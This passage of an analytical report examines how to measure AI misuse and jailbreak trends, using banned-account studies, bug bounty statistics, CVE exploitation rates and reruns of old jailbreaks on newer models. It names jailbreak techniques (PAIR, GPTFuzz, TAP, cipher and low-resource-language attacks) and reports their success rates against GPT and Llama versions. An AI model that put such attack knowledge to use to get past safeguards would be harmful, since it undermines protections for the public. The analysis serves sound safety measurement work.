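The most systematic of these publications is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by Anthropic staff members Guru, Moix and Klein (2026). They analysed 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

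Guru and colleagues conclude that more attackers are using AI for cyber operations and that their activity is becoming riskier. The data are weak evidence for the first claim. The researchers chose these 832 accounts because they had enough detail about them to identify the techniques used, so the sample size depends on record-keeping as well as on the number of attackers. It is also less than 0.06% of the number of accounts Anthropic banned in the second half of 2025 alone, though most of those bans may have had nothing to do with hacking.

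The evidence for greater risk is better but still open to doubt, because a share can rise when the rest of the sample shrinks. Suppose 500 of the accounts came from the first six months and 332 from the second. The number rated medium risk or higher would have risen only slightly, from 165 to 186, while low-risk accounts would have fallen from 335 to 146. The main change would then be a drop in the number of beginners in the sample.

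Better safeguards could make the average case look more dangerous even if the number of dangerous attackers stayed the same. If a provider blocks a beginner's first malicious request, the account may never build up enough activity for anyone to map. Anthropic has introduced such blocking on its most capable models. An attacker who gets further leaves a much longer record and is more likely to qualify for the sample.

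Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also point to changes in technique between the two halves of the year. Account discovery, in which an intruder lists the user accounts on a network, became 8.9% more frequent, and phishing became 8.6% less frequent. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) interprets this as a shift from using AI to break in to using it after a break-in. Such a shift fits the rise in risk scores, but both findings come from the same accounts, so a change in how accounts got into the sample could have produced both.

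The phishing figure covers a few hundred selected accounts, and Anthropic banned millions of accounts over roughly the same period. The figure is therefore not evidence that people are using AI less for phishing.

Case studies are much more useful for learning which attacks exist and what happens when a defence works. In the February 2026 report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. A count of refusals would have included the first request as a success for the safeguards.

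### Random samples with a published denominator

A provider could avoid most of these problems by labelling a random sample of its own traffic. Every six months, it would sample from all conversations, whether or not a detector had flagged them, and reviewers would label each sampled conversation using the same written standard each time. The provider would then publish the sample size, the number of sampled conversations that contained an attack, and the total number of conversations on its service. Dividing the number that contained an attack by the sample size gives the attempt rate, and multiplying that rate by the total number of conversations gives total attempts.

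Piet and colleagues did a small, partial version of this when they searched real chatbot queries for jailbreaks. Anthropic's half-yearly pages don't include such a sample or the number of active users.

The main practical difficulty is that attacks are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate a to rate b at the usual 5% significance level, a provider needs samples of about this size in each period:

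- conversations per sample = 7.85 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

The invented provider whose attempt rate fell from 200 to 100 per million conversations would need to label about 235,000 conversations in each period to detect the fall. At one minute each, that would take 3,900 hours per period, or roughly two years of work for one person. If the rate started at 0.27%, the share of jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues found, about 17,400 conversations per period would be enough to detect a halving.

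Sampling some conversations more heavily than others reduces the work. The provider could use a detector to divide its traffic into suspicious and ordinary conversations, label a large fraction of the suspicious ones and a small fraction of the rest, and combine the results:

- attempt rate = suspicious share of traffic × attack rate among suspicious conversations + ordinary share of traffic × attack rate among ordinary conversations

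Without the second term, the estimate would count only the attacks the detector caught. But the second term takes more work to estimate. If reviewers read 20,000 ordinary conversations and find no attacks, the attack rate among all such conversations could still be as high as 150 per million at the 95% confidence level. That is three-quarters of the invented provider's total attempt rate in its first year. A language model could do most of the labelling if people checked enough of its labels to correct for its errors.

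Reading conversations one at a time would also miss some abuse. OpenAI says a meaningful share of the threats it deals with falls into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating text or building a website, that could be innocent or malicious depending on the context. It therefore looks for patterns in what a person does over time. To measure this sort of abuse, a provider would have to sample accounts and review several weeks of activity for each. Sampling conversations should work reasonably well for jailbreaks, which are usually visible in the conversation itself.

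The standard will need to change as new techniques appear. When it does, reviewers can label the same sample under both the old and new versions. The difference between the two results shows how much of any rise or fall comes from the change in definition.

Privacy is a serious objection to random sampling. Reviewers would read the conversations of people who have given no cause for suspicion, many of whom will have written about their health or their marriage. Anthropic's classifiers already check conversations as they happen, but having a person read them is more intrusive. A provider could limit the harm by removing names before review, deleting the sample after labelling and publishing only totals. The chance of any particular conversation being sampled would also be small, about one in 1,300 if the invented provider drew 235,000 of the 300 million conversations in its second year.

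Letting users opt out of the sample would protect them better, but attackers have the most reason to opt out, so a rise in opt-outs could look like a fall in attacks. A provider that allowed opt-outs would at least have to publish what share of its traffic the sample excluded. The same applies to traffic from business customers whose contracts forbid the provider from reading their data.

Publishing the results could also help attackers, though how much depends on the level of detail. An overall attempt rate would help them very little, since they already know whether their own attempts succeed. A table of the techniques that detectors most often miss would be far more useful to them. Attackers seem to follow public discussion of how to recognise AI-assisted abuse. One scam network in OpenAI's October 2025 report asked ChatGPT to remove the long dashes from its writing, or deleted them by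 hand, after months of online debate about whether they were a sign of AI text.

A provider could therefore publish attempt rates for broad groups of techniques and keep its detection methods and their weaknesses private, or share those only with an outside auditor. Guru and colleagues have already published how many of the 832 accounts used malware development, obfuscation and other named techniques. Attackers would learn little new from attempt rates at that level of detail.

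## What bug bounty reports show

Companies also learn about weaknesses through bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding security flaws and reporting them privately. Bounty platforms publish yearly totals, and those for AI products have risen steeply. But a bounty report shows only that an attack is possible, and the number of reports depends heavily on how many people are looking, what they earn and what the company agrees to accept.

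### From submission to payment

A company sets the scope, which lists the products people may test and the kinds of flaw that qualify. A researcher who finds a possible flaw sends a submission with instructions for reproducing it. In triage, staff at the company or the platform check whether the flaw is real, within scope and new. A submission is valid if it describes a real flaw within scope. If someone else reported that flaw first, the submission is a duplicate and usually earns nothing. Rewards for other valid submissions depend mostly on severity.

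Most bug bounty submissions don't earn a payment. *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* describes the bounty that Sophos, a security company, has run since December 2017. It has received 7,091 submissions and paid for 1,343 flaws, or 19%. One recent submission was so vivid that engineers spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce the flaw before they realised it didn't exist.

Bounty data count discovered weaknesses, which are flaws that someone has found and shown to work. A weakness is exploited when an attacker uses it against a real target, and each attempt to do so is an attack. In 2022, Sophos paid $20,000 for a report of a flaw and later found that attackers had been using it before the report arrived. This counts as one valid report, whether the attackers had used the flaw against ten organisations or ten thousand. Because companies usually fix the flaws they pay for, a rise in valid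 reports could even lead to fewer successful attacks.

### AI flaws on HackerOne

HackerOne is a bounty platform that hosted more than 1,950 customer programmes in 2025. Its *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) compares the year from July 2024 to June 2025 with the year before. Valid AI reports rose 210%, valid reports of prompt injection rose 540%, and the number of programmes involving AI rose 270% to 1,121.

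All three figures cover the same period, so dividing one by another is reasonable. AI reports grew to 3.1 times their earlier number and programmes to 3.7 times theirs, so AI reports per programme fell by about 16% (3.1 / 3.7 ≈ 0.84). Prompt injection reports grew to 6.4 times their earlier number, so prompt injection reports per programme rose by about 73% (6.4 / 3.7 ≈ 1.73).

The 16% fall is poor evidence that AI products became harder to break. HackerOne (2025) said in a press release that all 1,121 programmes had AI in scope, but the full report also counts programmes that received a valid AI report without having AI in scope. A valid AI report can therefore add a programme to the count and lower the average number of reports per programme. Suppose 300 programmes receive 900 AI reports, an average of three. The next year they receive 900 again, and 200 other programmes that never listed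 AI in their scope receive one each. The average falls to 2.2, even though the total rises to 1,100.

Programmes are also a poor measure of exposure, because one might cover a small shop's support chatbot and another an assistant with a hundred million users. They differ in how much attention they get, too. HackerOne found that programmes whose scope had been updated in the last six months received over four times as many submissions as those last updated more than 18 months ago.

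The time skilled people spend searching would be a better denominator. HackerOne has only a rough proxy, the share of surveyed researchers who test AI systems, which rose from 9% to 19%. The last row of the table assumes the total number of researchers stayed the same.

| Reports divided by | Change in the divisor | AI reports | Prompt injection reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (raw count) | None | +210% | +540% |
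| Programmes with AI in scope or a valid AI report | +270% | −16% | +73% |
| Share of researchers who test AI | +111% | +47% | +203% |

A year later, HackerOne (2026) reported that valid AI reports had grown 222% in two years. If the base and the definition are the same as before, they grew only about 4% in the second year (3.22 / 3.1 ≈ 1.04).

In an interview for *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Kara Sprague gave a matching figure for programmes, saying that the number with AI assets in scope had doubled in two years. On these figures, AI reports per programme rose by 61%, whereas on the earlier ones they fell by 16%. The two programme counts almost certainly use different definitions, because otherwise the number of programmes would have nearly quadrupled in the first year and then dropped by almost half in the second.

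In March 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a paid test for prompt injection and cited a 540% "year-over-year" increase in such flaws, without giving dates. This is presumably the October 2025 figure, the most quoted of these numbers, which covers a year that ended nine months before the launch. Someone who thought the two announcements described successive years would conclude that reports had grown 41-fold. The launch headline also gave 540% as the increase in "AI vulnerabilities" in general, which had risen 210%.

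### How incentives move the count

Total rewards for valid AI reports rose 339% in the year to June 2025, while the number of reports rose 210%, so the average reward per report rose by about 42% (4.39 / 3.1 ≈ 1.42). Higher pay probably attracted some of the extra reports. In HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can't Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report*, the bounty hunter Justin Gardner also attributed the increase to companies building AI into far more of their products' working parts. Both explanations are probably true, but the published totals don't show how much each contributed.

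Cuts in pay, by contrast, seem to reduce the number of reports. HackerOne examined 68 cases between 2018 and 2025 in which a programme reduced its bounties by at least 20%. On average, programmes received 22% fewer valid reports in the 12 weeks after the cut than in the 12 weeks before. HackerOne doesn't mention a comparison group, and a company might cut bounties just after a burst of reports has drained its budget, when reports would have dropped anyway.

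The result for critical flaws is less certain. HackerOne reports that they fell by half, but Williams writes in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* that half of the programmes saw a decline. If Williams is right, that is about what we would expect by chance.

Changes in scope can remove a whole class of attack from the count. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't qualify as ordinary security flaws. It covers indirect prompt injections that make an agent do something harmful or leak a user's data. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI leaves to private campaigns such as its biology bounty. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled that bounty's reward for a universal jailbreak. The public programme could therefore receive no valid jailbreak reports even in a year when jailbreaking was widespread.

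OpenAI may also move submissions between the new bounty and its older security bounty, which had paid for reports of 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A fall in one programme's count could just mean that staff were sending more reports to the other.

An injection also has to work at least half the time to qualify. Suppose OpenAI improves an agent so that a certain injection works 40% of the time instead of 60%. The injection no longer counts as a valid finding, but an attacker who exposes 1,000 users' agents to it will still hijack about 400 of them.

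AI has made submissions much easier to write. In April 2026, HackerOne (2026) reported that submissions had grown 76% in a year, reaching a record in March, and that the share it could confirm as exploitable had held steady at about 25%. Confirmed flaws should therefore have grown by about 76%. But HackerOne's 2026 report draws on 92,194 valid reports for the year to June, only 9% more than the 84,900 the year before. Perhaps the 76% compares one month with the same month a year earlier, or many submissions were still waiting for triage. Either way, the number of submissions could be a very misleading measure of how many flaws are discovered.

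Some projects have responded by no longer paying. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, ended its bounty on 31 January 2026. daniel.haxx.se's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) calls this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". According to daniel.haxx.se's *curl security moves again* (2026), the project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, but decided within a month that leaving had been a mistake and moved back. Statistics on bounties paid therefore no longer include curl, while counts of reports on HackerOne are missing only a few weeks of its data.

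Other projects restrict who can report. Node.js accepts submissions through HackerOne only from researchers with a good enough track record (*New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). Newcomers have to contact the security team another way, so real flaws they find may never be counted in HackerOne's totals.

A platform could remove much of this distortion by publishing the trend for a fixed group of programmes that kept the same scope, rewards and entry rules in both years. The trend would still be affected by researchers shifting their interest from one kind of flaw to another.

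### Did older flaws become rarer?

That may have happened with two much older kinds of flaw. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run code in the browser of someone visiting a vulnerable website. SQL injection lets an attacker send commands to a website's database, for example through a search box. On HackerOne, valid reports of both fell in the year to June 2025, while the total number of valid reports rose 7%.

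HackerOne's explanation is that such bugs "are no longer easy, high-value targets for attackers and researchers". This could mean that the flaws have become rarer, less rewarding to report, or both.

If companies had simply cut what they pay, the average reward per report should have fallen. The table gives this average, calculated from HackerOne's totals. It includes two kinds of flaw that became more common in the data: insecure direct object references, where a user can open someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request, and improper access control, a broader category of missing permission checks.

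| Type of flaw | Valid reports | Change in reports | Average reward per report | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 13,197 | −14% | $635 | +8% |
| SQL injection | 1,213 | −23% | $1,074 | −1% |
| Insecure direct object reference | 6,016 | +29% | $1,265 | −5% |
| Improper access control | 8,787 | +18% | $1,001 | +1% |

Lower rewards alone don't explain these figures, because the average reward for cross-site scripting rose as reports fell, while the average for object references slipped as reports grew. But the averages cover only valid reports, and researchers also consider the unpaid hours they spend on duplicates and unsuccessful searches. If a flaw takes longer to find, or an automated tool is more likely to find it first, hunting for it pays less per hour even at the same reward.

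Williams reports that cross-site scripting made up 78% of the valid findings from "hackbots", programs that search for flaws with little human help. Hackbots produced about 560 valid reports, so roughly 440 were for cross-site scripting, or 3% of the cross-site scripting total. That is too few to have displaced the 2,000 or so reports that disappeared. However, companies may have used similar tools on their own websites before bounty hunters searched them, in which case the flaws really would be rarer.

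Other evidence conflicts with this. In the same report, HackerOne warns that AI-assisted coding is reintroducing cross-site scripting and injection flaws "at scale". Wordfence (2025), which runs a bounty for WordPress software, counted five serious flaws of these two kinds in July 2025 and 23 by October, while the number of active researchers rose only from 69 to 99. The contradiction is mild, because those months fall just after HackerOne's reporting year and one or two busy researchers could account for the increase.

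HackerOne's figures could reflect a real decline, but a change in what researchers look for would explain them about as well. To find out which, someone could pay testers to spend a fixed number of hours each year looking for these flaws on a random sample of websites.

Security researchers have long known about this problem. The VIM mailing list's *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* (2006) announced an analysis of public reports by type of flaw, with the stated purpose of understanding research trends. It cautioned that the reports came from an "uncontrolled population" of researchers with diverse goals. The recent growth in prompt injection reports should be read the same way, since 82% of the researchers HackerOne surveyed were developing skills in prompt injection. If they move on, reports will probably fall whether or not models have become more resistant to it.

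### Many more flaws found, few exploited

In software generally, far more flaws are discovered than attackers exploit. Most publicly known flaws get an entry in a catalogue called CVE. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly entries doubled in 2026. By mid-November the year's total had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, attributes most of the increase to AI and says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

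The number of flaws has doubled while the share exploited has held steady, so attackers are exploiting twice as many, roughly 1,400 instead of 700. The share for recent flaws is also likely to rise, because flaws are often added to the list of exploited flaws months after publication. The median delay was 80 days in VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, so it is too early for many flaws published in the autumn to have been added.

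A fairer comparison gives every flaw the same amount of time to be exploited. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck found that this number held steady even as new entries climbed, so the share exploited in the first month must have fallen. This drop is much better evidence of a gap between discovery and exploitation than the overall share is.

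The gap is even wider for flaws that AI finds. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for flaws in software, had reported more than 23,000 findings. Only 126 had become CVE entries, and VulnCheck could confirm that attackers had exploited one. Many findings may have been awaiting checks or repairs, and VulnCheck's count would miss secret exploitation. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of all 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributed to AI-assisted discovery, about the same share as for flaws in general.

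### Duplicates and the cost of a new finding

Two other measures are better than the number of reports for judging how many flaws remain. One is the duplicate rate, the share of valid findings that another researcher had already reported. Suppose a product has 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and one researcher has reported 20 that the company hasn't fixed yet. A second researcher's next finding has a 2% chance of being a duplicate. If the product had only 100 flaws, the chance would be 20%. A rising duplicate rate therefore suggests that researchers are running out of new flaws to find, and the overlap between their findings can help estimate how many remain undiscovered.

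This works only if the researchers search independently. Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, points out that people who hunt for bugs with the same AI models share the same blind spots. They could keep reporting the same flaws to a company, raising its duplicate rate while the flaws the models miss remain.

A low duplicate rate can also mislead. Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, reports on a comparison of AI tools that check software for flaws. Such low agreement might mean that the software has a huge number of flaws, or that the tools raise many false alarms, which rarely coincide. The calculation should therefore include only confirmed flaws. Fast repairs also lower the rate, because nobody can find a flaw again once the company has fixed it.

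Companies also have to group language model findings by technique. If a company counted every rewording of an attack as a separate flaw, it would see few duplicate reports even if little was left to discover.

The other measure is the effort or price of each new finding. In *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, Christey (2006) suggested judging a product by how thoroughly people had audited it, who they were, and how complex its flaws had become, rather than by its long history of bugs. Sophos also watches for growing complexity in its firewall, where flaws have become more niche and harder to exploit over time. It takes this as a sign that its basic defences are working.

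Prices are easier to obtain than hours but harder to interpret. The 42% rise in HackerOne's average reward for an AI report could mean that flaws had become harder to find, that researchers were finding more serious ones, or that companies had become more worried about AI. Hours can also mislead, because better tools reduce the time needed to find a flaw. A new model might cut the search from 40 hours to four even though the product is no weaker. The company would still have reason to worry, because attackers can use the model too.

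Ignoring effort altogether is worse, because there may be fewer fixes only because fewer people are working on them. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, tested whether fixes slow as flaws become scarcer. Across 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software, they found that the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), the best-known precedent for measuring a decline in flaws, Ozment and Schechter asked whether the operating system OpenBSD became more secure with age. They followed 7.5 years of vulnerability reports across fifteen versions and separated old code from new. About 61% of the lines in the latest version were "foundational", meaning they predated the first version in the study and had not changed since. Of the reported vulnerabilities, 62% had been present since that first version. They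 found strong statistical evidence that reports of these foundational vulnerabilities were becoming less frequent.

This design's strength is that the target stays the same. Programmers can't add flaws to code they don't touch, so every repair leaves fewer to find. HackerOne's totals, by contrast, cover a collection of products that changes every year. The design doesn't control for researchers' effort, so reports on old code would also become less frequent if researchers lost interest in it.

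Rescorla, however, had already found in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that the available data couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* and added nine years of data on Firefox. Both became more secure with time, which makes a temporary loss of interest a less likely explanation for the original result. Shi and colleagues also found that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code, so much of the improvement seems to come from years of finding and fixing old flaws.

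An AI company could copy this approach by keeping one version of a model available, offering the same reward for several years and recording how many hours of testing each new technique took to find. Companies usually replace a model long before that, so reports on it may fall only because researchers have moved on to its successor. Even a clear decline would be evidence of fewer weaknesses rather than fewer attacks, because people can keep trying a jailbreak for years after it stops working.

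## Rerunning old attacks on new models

Researchers can test whether old jailbreaks still work by running the same collection of attacks on each new model and recording how often the attacks succeed. This is closer to a controlled experiment than counting decoy visits, bans or bounty reports, because the attacks stay the same while the models change. But the researchers run all the attacks themselves, so the results can't show whether attacks on deployed models are becoming more or less common.

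### What a rerun measures

A model's susceptibility to a fixed set of attacks is the share of those attacks that succeed against it. The success rate in real use also depends on which methods people choose:

- attack success rate in use = sum, over all methods, of (share of attempts using the method × success rate of the method)

A rerun estimates the success rate of each method in the set. It gives no information about the shares or about methods outside the set.

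Suppose 90% of attempts use old prompts, which succeed half the time, and 10% use newly written prompts, which succeed 80% of the time. The overall success rate is 53%. The provider then trains its model on the old prompts, and their success rate falls to 5%. A rerun of the old prompts would show a 90% decline. If attackers respond by using new prompts for half their attempts, the overall success rate falls only to 42.5%, a decline of about 20%. The number of attempts could even rise, because someone whose usual prompt has stopped working may try ten others.

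A careful rerun goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers choose a set of harmful requests, combine each one with every attack method, and save the resulting prompts. They don't change the prompts afterwards.
2. They choose dated versions of the models. A general name such as "gpt-3.5-turbo" can lead to one version today and another tomorrow.
3. They send each prompt several times, because a model's replies vary at random and it may refuse once and comply the next time.
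4. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether each reply counts as a success. People check a sample of its verdicts.
5. They also send the harmful requests without any jailbreak.

Models answer some harmful requests even without a jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests. The models gave unsafe replies 11.1% of the time without a jailbreak and 18.7% with one, so the jailbreaks added 7.6 percentage points. This difference can mislead if it is reported without the two rates. If a later version answered more harmful requests without a jailbreak, the difference could shrink even though the model had become less safe.

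### Newer models resist old attacks better

*JailMeter* is the most recent comparison across several generations of models. It combined 60 harmful requests with 11 published jailbreak methods and ran the resulting 660 attacks on four Llama models and eight GPT models. It counted an attack as successful only if the reply fully answered the original request. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within a single family.

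With 60 requests per method, a measured success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring versions mean little. The overall trend is more convincing because it appears across many methods.

Smaller models often looked safer than larger ones, with lower attack success rates, because they couldn't follow complicated jailbreak instructions and gave incoherent or off-topic replies. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), translating harmful questions into a language with little training data worked 76% of the time against GPT-4 but only 18% of the time against Vicuna, a small model that was the easiest of the eight tested to jailbreak overall.

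An old attack can therefore become more effective as models improve, because a newer model is capable enough to follow it. If developers then train that model to refuse, the success rate falls again. A series that begins with weak models could miss most of the safety improvement, or make a newer model look less safe than its predecessor when it is only more capable.

### Setbacks between versions

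Earlier reruns found less steady progress. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023), later extended to newer models, measured how often successive GPT versions refused harmful questions. The table shows refusal rates for two automated jailbreak methods, GPTFuzz and PAIR, and for the same questions without a jailbreak.

| Version | Refused under GPTFuzz | Refused under PAIR | Refused without a jailbreak |
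|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 14% | 25% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 56% | 36% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 25% | 23% | 98% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 21% | 50% | 54% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 34% | 55% | 91% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 54% | 68% | 85% |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 14% | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 22% | 11% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 46% | 22% | 68% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 55% | 23% | 72% |

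GPT-4 improved steadily against GPTFuzz through January 2024, but the next version refused less often than the first, so anyone who stopped testing in January would have missed the reversal. Moving to a new model family could also undo progress. The first GPT-4o refused 11% of PAIR attacks, compared with 63% for the GPT-4 version released a month earlier.

These setbacks are compatible with long-term improvement, but they make it risky to infer a trend from two or three versions. It is also unclear how far Liu and colleagues held the attacks constant. In their overview, they say they prepared the attacks in advance with other models, but when they describe the jailbreaks, they say they refined them using the target's own replies. If they refined the attacks separately for each version, the table measures resistance to two attack methods rather than to a fixed set of prompts.

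Chu and colleagues repeated their tests every two weeks, so they could see the effect of a model change. On 16 February 2024, the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" switched from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 one. Human-written jailbreaks and most methods that disguise the request became much less effective, while GPTFuzz, PAIR and a similar automated method called TAP remained roughly as effective as before. Liu and colleagues' figures for the same two versions are consistent with this, showing little change under PAIR and a modest rise in refusals under GPTFuzz, though the two papers share several authors.

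The name "GPT-4" referred to the same version of the model throughout, and the results for it barely changed. If a fault in the judge or the test software had caused the drop on GPT-3.5, it should have affected GPT-4 as well.

### Old prompts and fresh ones

The difference between human-written and automated attacks is even clearer in an experiment that compared them directly. In *All in How You Ask for It*, Takemoto (2024) attacked three versions of GPT-3.5 with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules forbade the model to answer.

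For the first kind of attack, Takemoto used human-written jailbreaks that other researchers had collected from online communities. He tried each question with 24 of these prompts and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. The second kind was an automated method that wrote new prompts against each version it attacked, with up to 25 attempts per question.

| GPT-3.5 version | Old human-written prompts | Freshly generated prompts |
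|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 77.2% | Above 80% |
| June 2023 | 66.1% | Above 80% |
| November 2023 | 51.3% | 81.0% |

Rerunning only the old prompts would have shown susceptibility falling by a third in eight months, but the updates made almost no difference against the automated method. Takemoto's explanation is that human-written prompts are limited in number and a provider can block the known ones, whereas the automated method creates new prompts after the update.

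The averages understate the gap between old and fresh prompts because many of the questions are mild. The November version answered 97% of the questions about political lobbying without any jailbreak. For questions about illegal activity, it answered none when asked directly, 10% with the old prompts and 60% with fresh ones. On a separate set of 50 requests for harmful behaviour, the old prompts succeeded 8% of the time and the fresh ones 80%.

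There are two good reasons to doubt that the true success rate of the fresh prompts was as high as 80%. First, the judge was GPT-3.5, and a judge's mistakes matter more when an attack gets many attempts. A judge that wrongly accepts 2% of failed replies has about a 40% chance of accepting at least one of 25 independent failures. Second, the fresh prompts may have drifted from the original question. *JailMeter* found that methods which repeatedly reword a request often get a willing reply that doesn't answer it, and that stricter judging substantially lowers their success rates.

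The flat trend is harder to dismiss than the level. Takemoto used the same method, judge and number of attempts on all three versions, so these errors could hide a real decline only if they grew at about the same rate. The old prompts also had almost as many attempts, so the judge's mistakes should have raised their score too.

Other results suggest how the updates worked. Across the same three versions, 55 widely shared human-written prompts succeeded on average 69%, 67% and then 10% of the time. The same questions without a jailbreak succeeded 41% or 42% of the time in each version, so by November adding one of these prompts made success much less likely. Many of the prompts that had stopped working made the model refuse even to add one and one. Apparently, either the model had learned to recognise the prompts or OpenAI had put a filter in front of it that did. Rewording the prompts or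 adding typing errors brought the average success rate back up to between 27% and 39%.

The fall from 69% to 10% is much steeper than the one Takemoto measured, partly because the two tests count success differently. If a provider blocks 20 of the 24 prompts for a question, an average over all prompts drops sharply, but Takemoto's result stays the same as long as one of the other four works. The average reflects the chances of someone who copies one prompt from a website, and Takemoto's rule those of someone willing to try the whole list.

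Putting harmless requests into old jailbreaks is an easy way to investigate why those jailbreaks work less often on a new model. If the model answers the harmless requests but refuses the harmful ones, its refusals probably depend on what the user is asking for. If it refuses both, it is reacting to the jailbreak's wording, and a reworded version may still work. If it gives garbled answers to both, it may be unable to parse the jailbreak.

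Recent attacks can also become less effective on newer models. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports that four older attacks never succeeded on one set of requests against GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model than those in its main tests. The paper's own recent attack became much less effective but still sometimes worked. The researchers had disclosed that attack beforehand, so the drop may partly reflect training against it. Even so, Takemoto's experiment does not show that updates never help against new methods.

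A falling success rate on a fixed set of attacks is therefore good evidence that people who copy old prompts will succeed less often. This is a benefit because many people can only copy. The falling rate is weak evidence about attackers who can write their own prompts. For them, a more useful measure is how much expert time and money a new jailbreak takes.

### Attacks chosen because they once worked

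Researchers choose attacks for a test set because the attacks have worked on some model, and that alone makes a lower success rate on later models likely. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate prompts, and each works on a random 10% of models. Researchers test them all on model A and keep the 100 that work. If model B is equally safe, about ten of those 100 will work on it, so the rerun will show a decline of about 90%.

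Real jailbreaks carry over from one model to another far better than that, but they still lose much of their effectiveness. Chu and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded 80% of the time when it generated prompts for GPT-4. Prompts it had generated for Vicuna succeeded only 40% of the time on GPT-4, about the same as the 38% for asking directly. If GPT-4 had been Vicuna's successor, rerunning the old prompts would have suggested a large improvement that disappeared as soon as someone ran PAIR again.

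Takemoto used either GPT-3.5 or Google's Gemini-Pro to help write new prompts, then attacked both models with them.

| Model under attack | Success when it helped write the prompts | Success when the other model helped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 65.1% |
| Gemini-Pro | 83.3% | 67.1% |

Gemini-Pro appears 14 points safer than GPT-3.5 when both are tested on prompts that GPT-3.5 helped write, but 18 points less safe on prompts that Gemini-Pro helped write. Most of each difference must come from whether the model under attack is the one that helped write the prompts.

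This effect could explain part of the decline that *JailMeter* reports, because the paper used Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-4o-mini wherever a method needed a model to build its attacks. Prompts tuned to those two models would probably work somewhat less well on any other. But that should weaken the attacks on models older than GPT-4o-mini as well as on newer ones.

Researchers can check for selection by building a second set of attacks on the new model and trying it on the old one. If the old attacks' success rate is 30 points lower on the new model, and the new attacks' success rate is 30 points lower on the old model, there is little sign that either model is safer. If the new attacks work just as well on the old model, the improvement is probably real.

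The success rate also depends on the mix of techniques in the set. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks selected from Anthropic's bug bounty, expert testers at the British and American AI safety institutes, and academic papers. Most came from people who had attacked deployed safeguards, which makes the set more realistic than one drawn from papers alone. But 19 of the 28 hide the request in a cipher. If all 28 worked equally well and a developer trained its next model to refuse text in cipher, the success rate on the set would fall by about two-thirds, even though the developer had blocked only one kind of attack.

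### When developers know the test

Developers can train on a public set of attacks, deliberately or because copies end up in text they collect from the web. The model then does better on the test than on similar attacks it hasn't seen. To limit this, Maple and colleagues keep their attacks secret and show the details only to authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Secrecy is easier with open-weight models, like the eight they tested, because researchers can run them on their own computers, whereas testing a hosted model means sending the prompts to its developer.

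A model may recognise familiar techniques even when the test set is secret. Maple and colleagues found that three of the five larger models they tested gave fewer unsafe replies with a jailbreak than without one. They suggest several possible reasons, including real robustness, errors by the judge, and refusals triggered by the look of a jailbreak rather than by the harmful request inside it. Comparing results on a public set and a secret set that use the same techniques would help to separate these explanations. If a new model improved greatly on the public set but hardly at all on the secret one, it had probably learned the specific prompts in the public set.

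A model's score can also improve because the model has become less useful. As Maple and colleagues put it, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2-7B, on about 20,000 safety examples. Its refusal rate under PAIR rose from 17% to 86%, but its accuracy at classifying sentences as positive or negative fell from 84% to 52%. Few companies would release a model that had lost so much ability, but smaller losses could easily go unnoticed unless the rerun includes ordinary tasks.

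### Judges, filters and retired models

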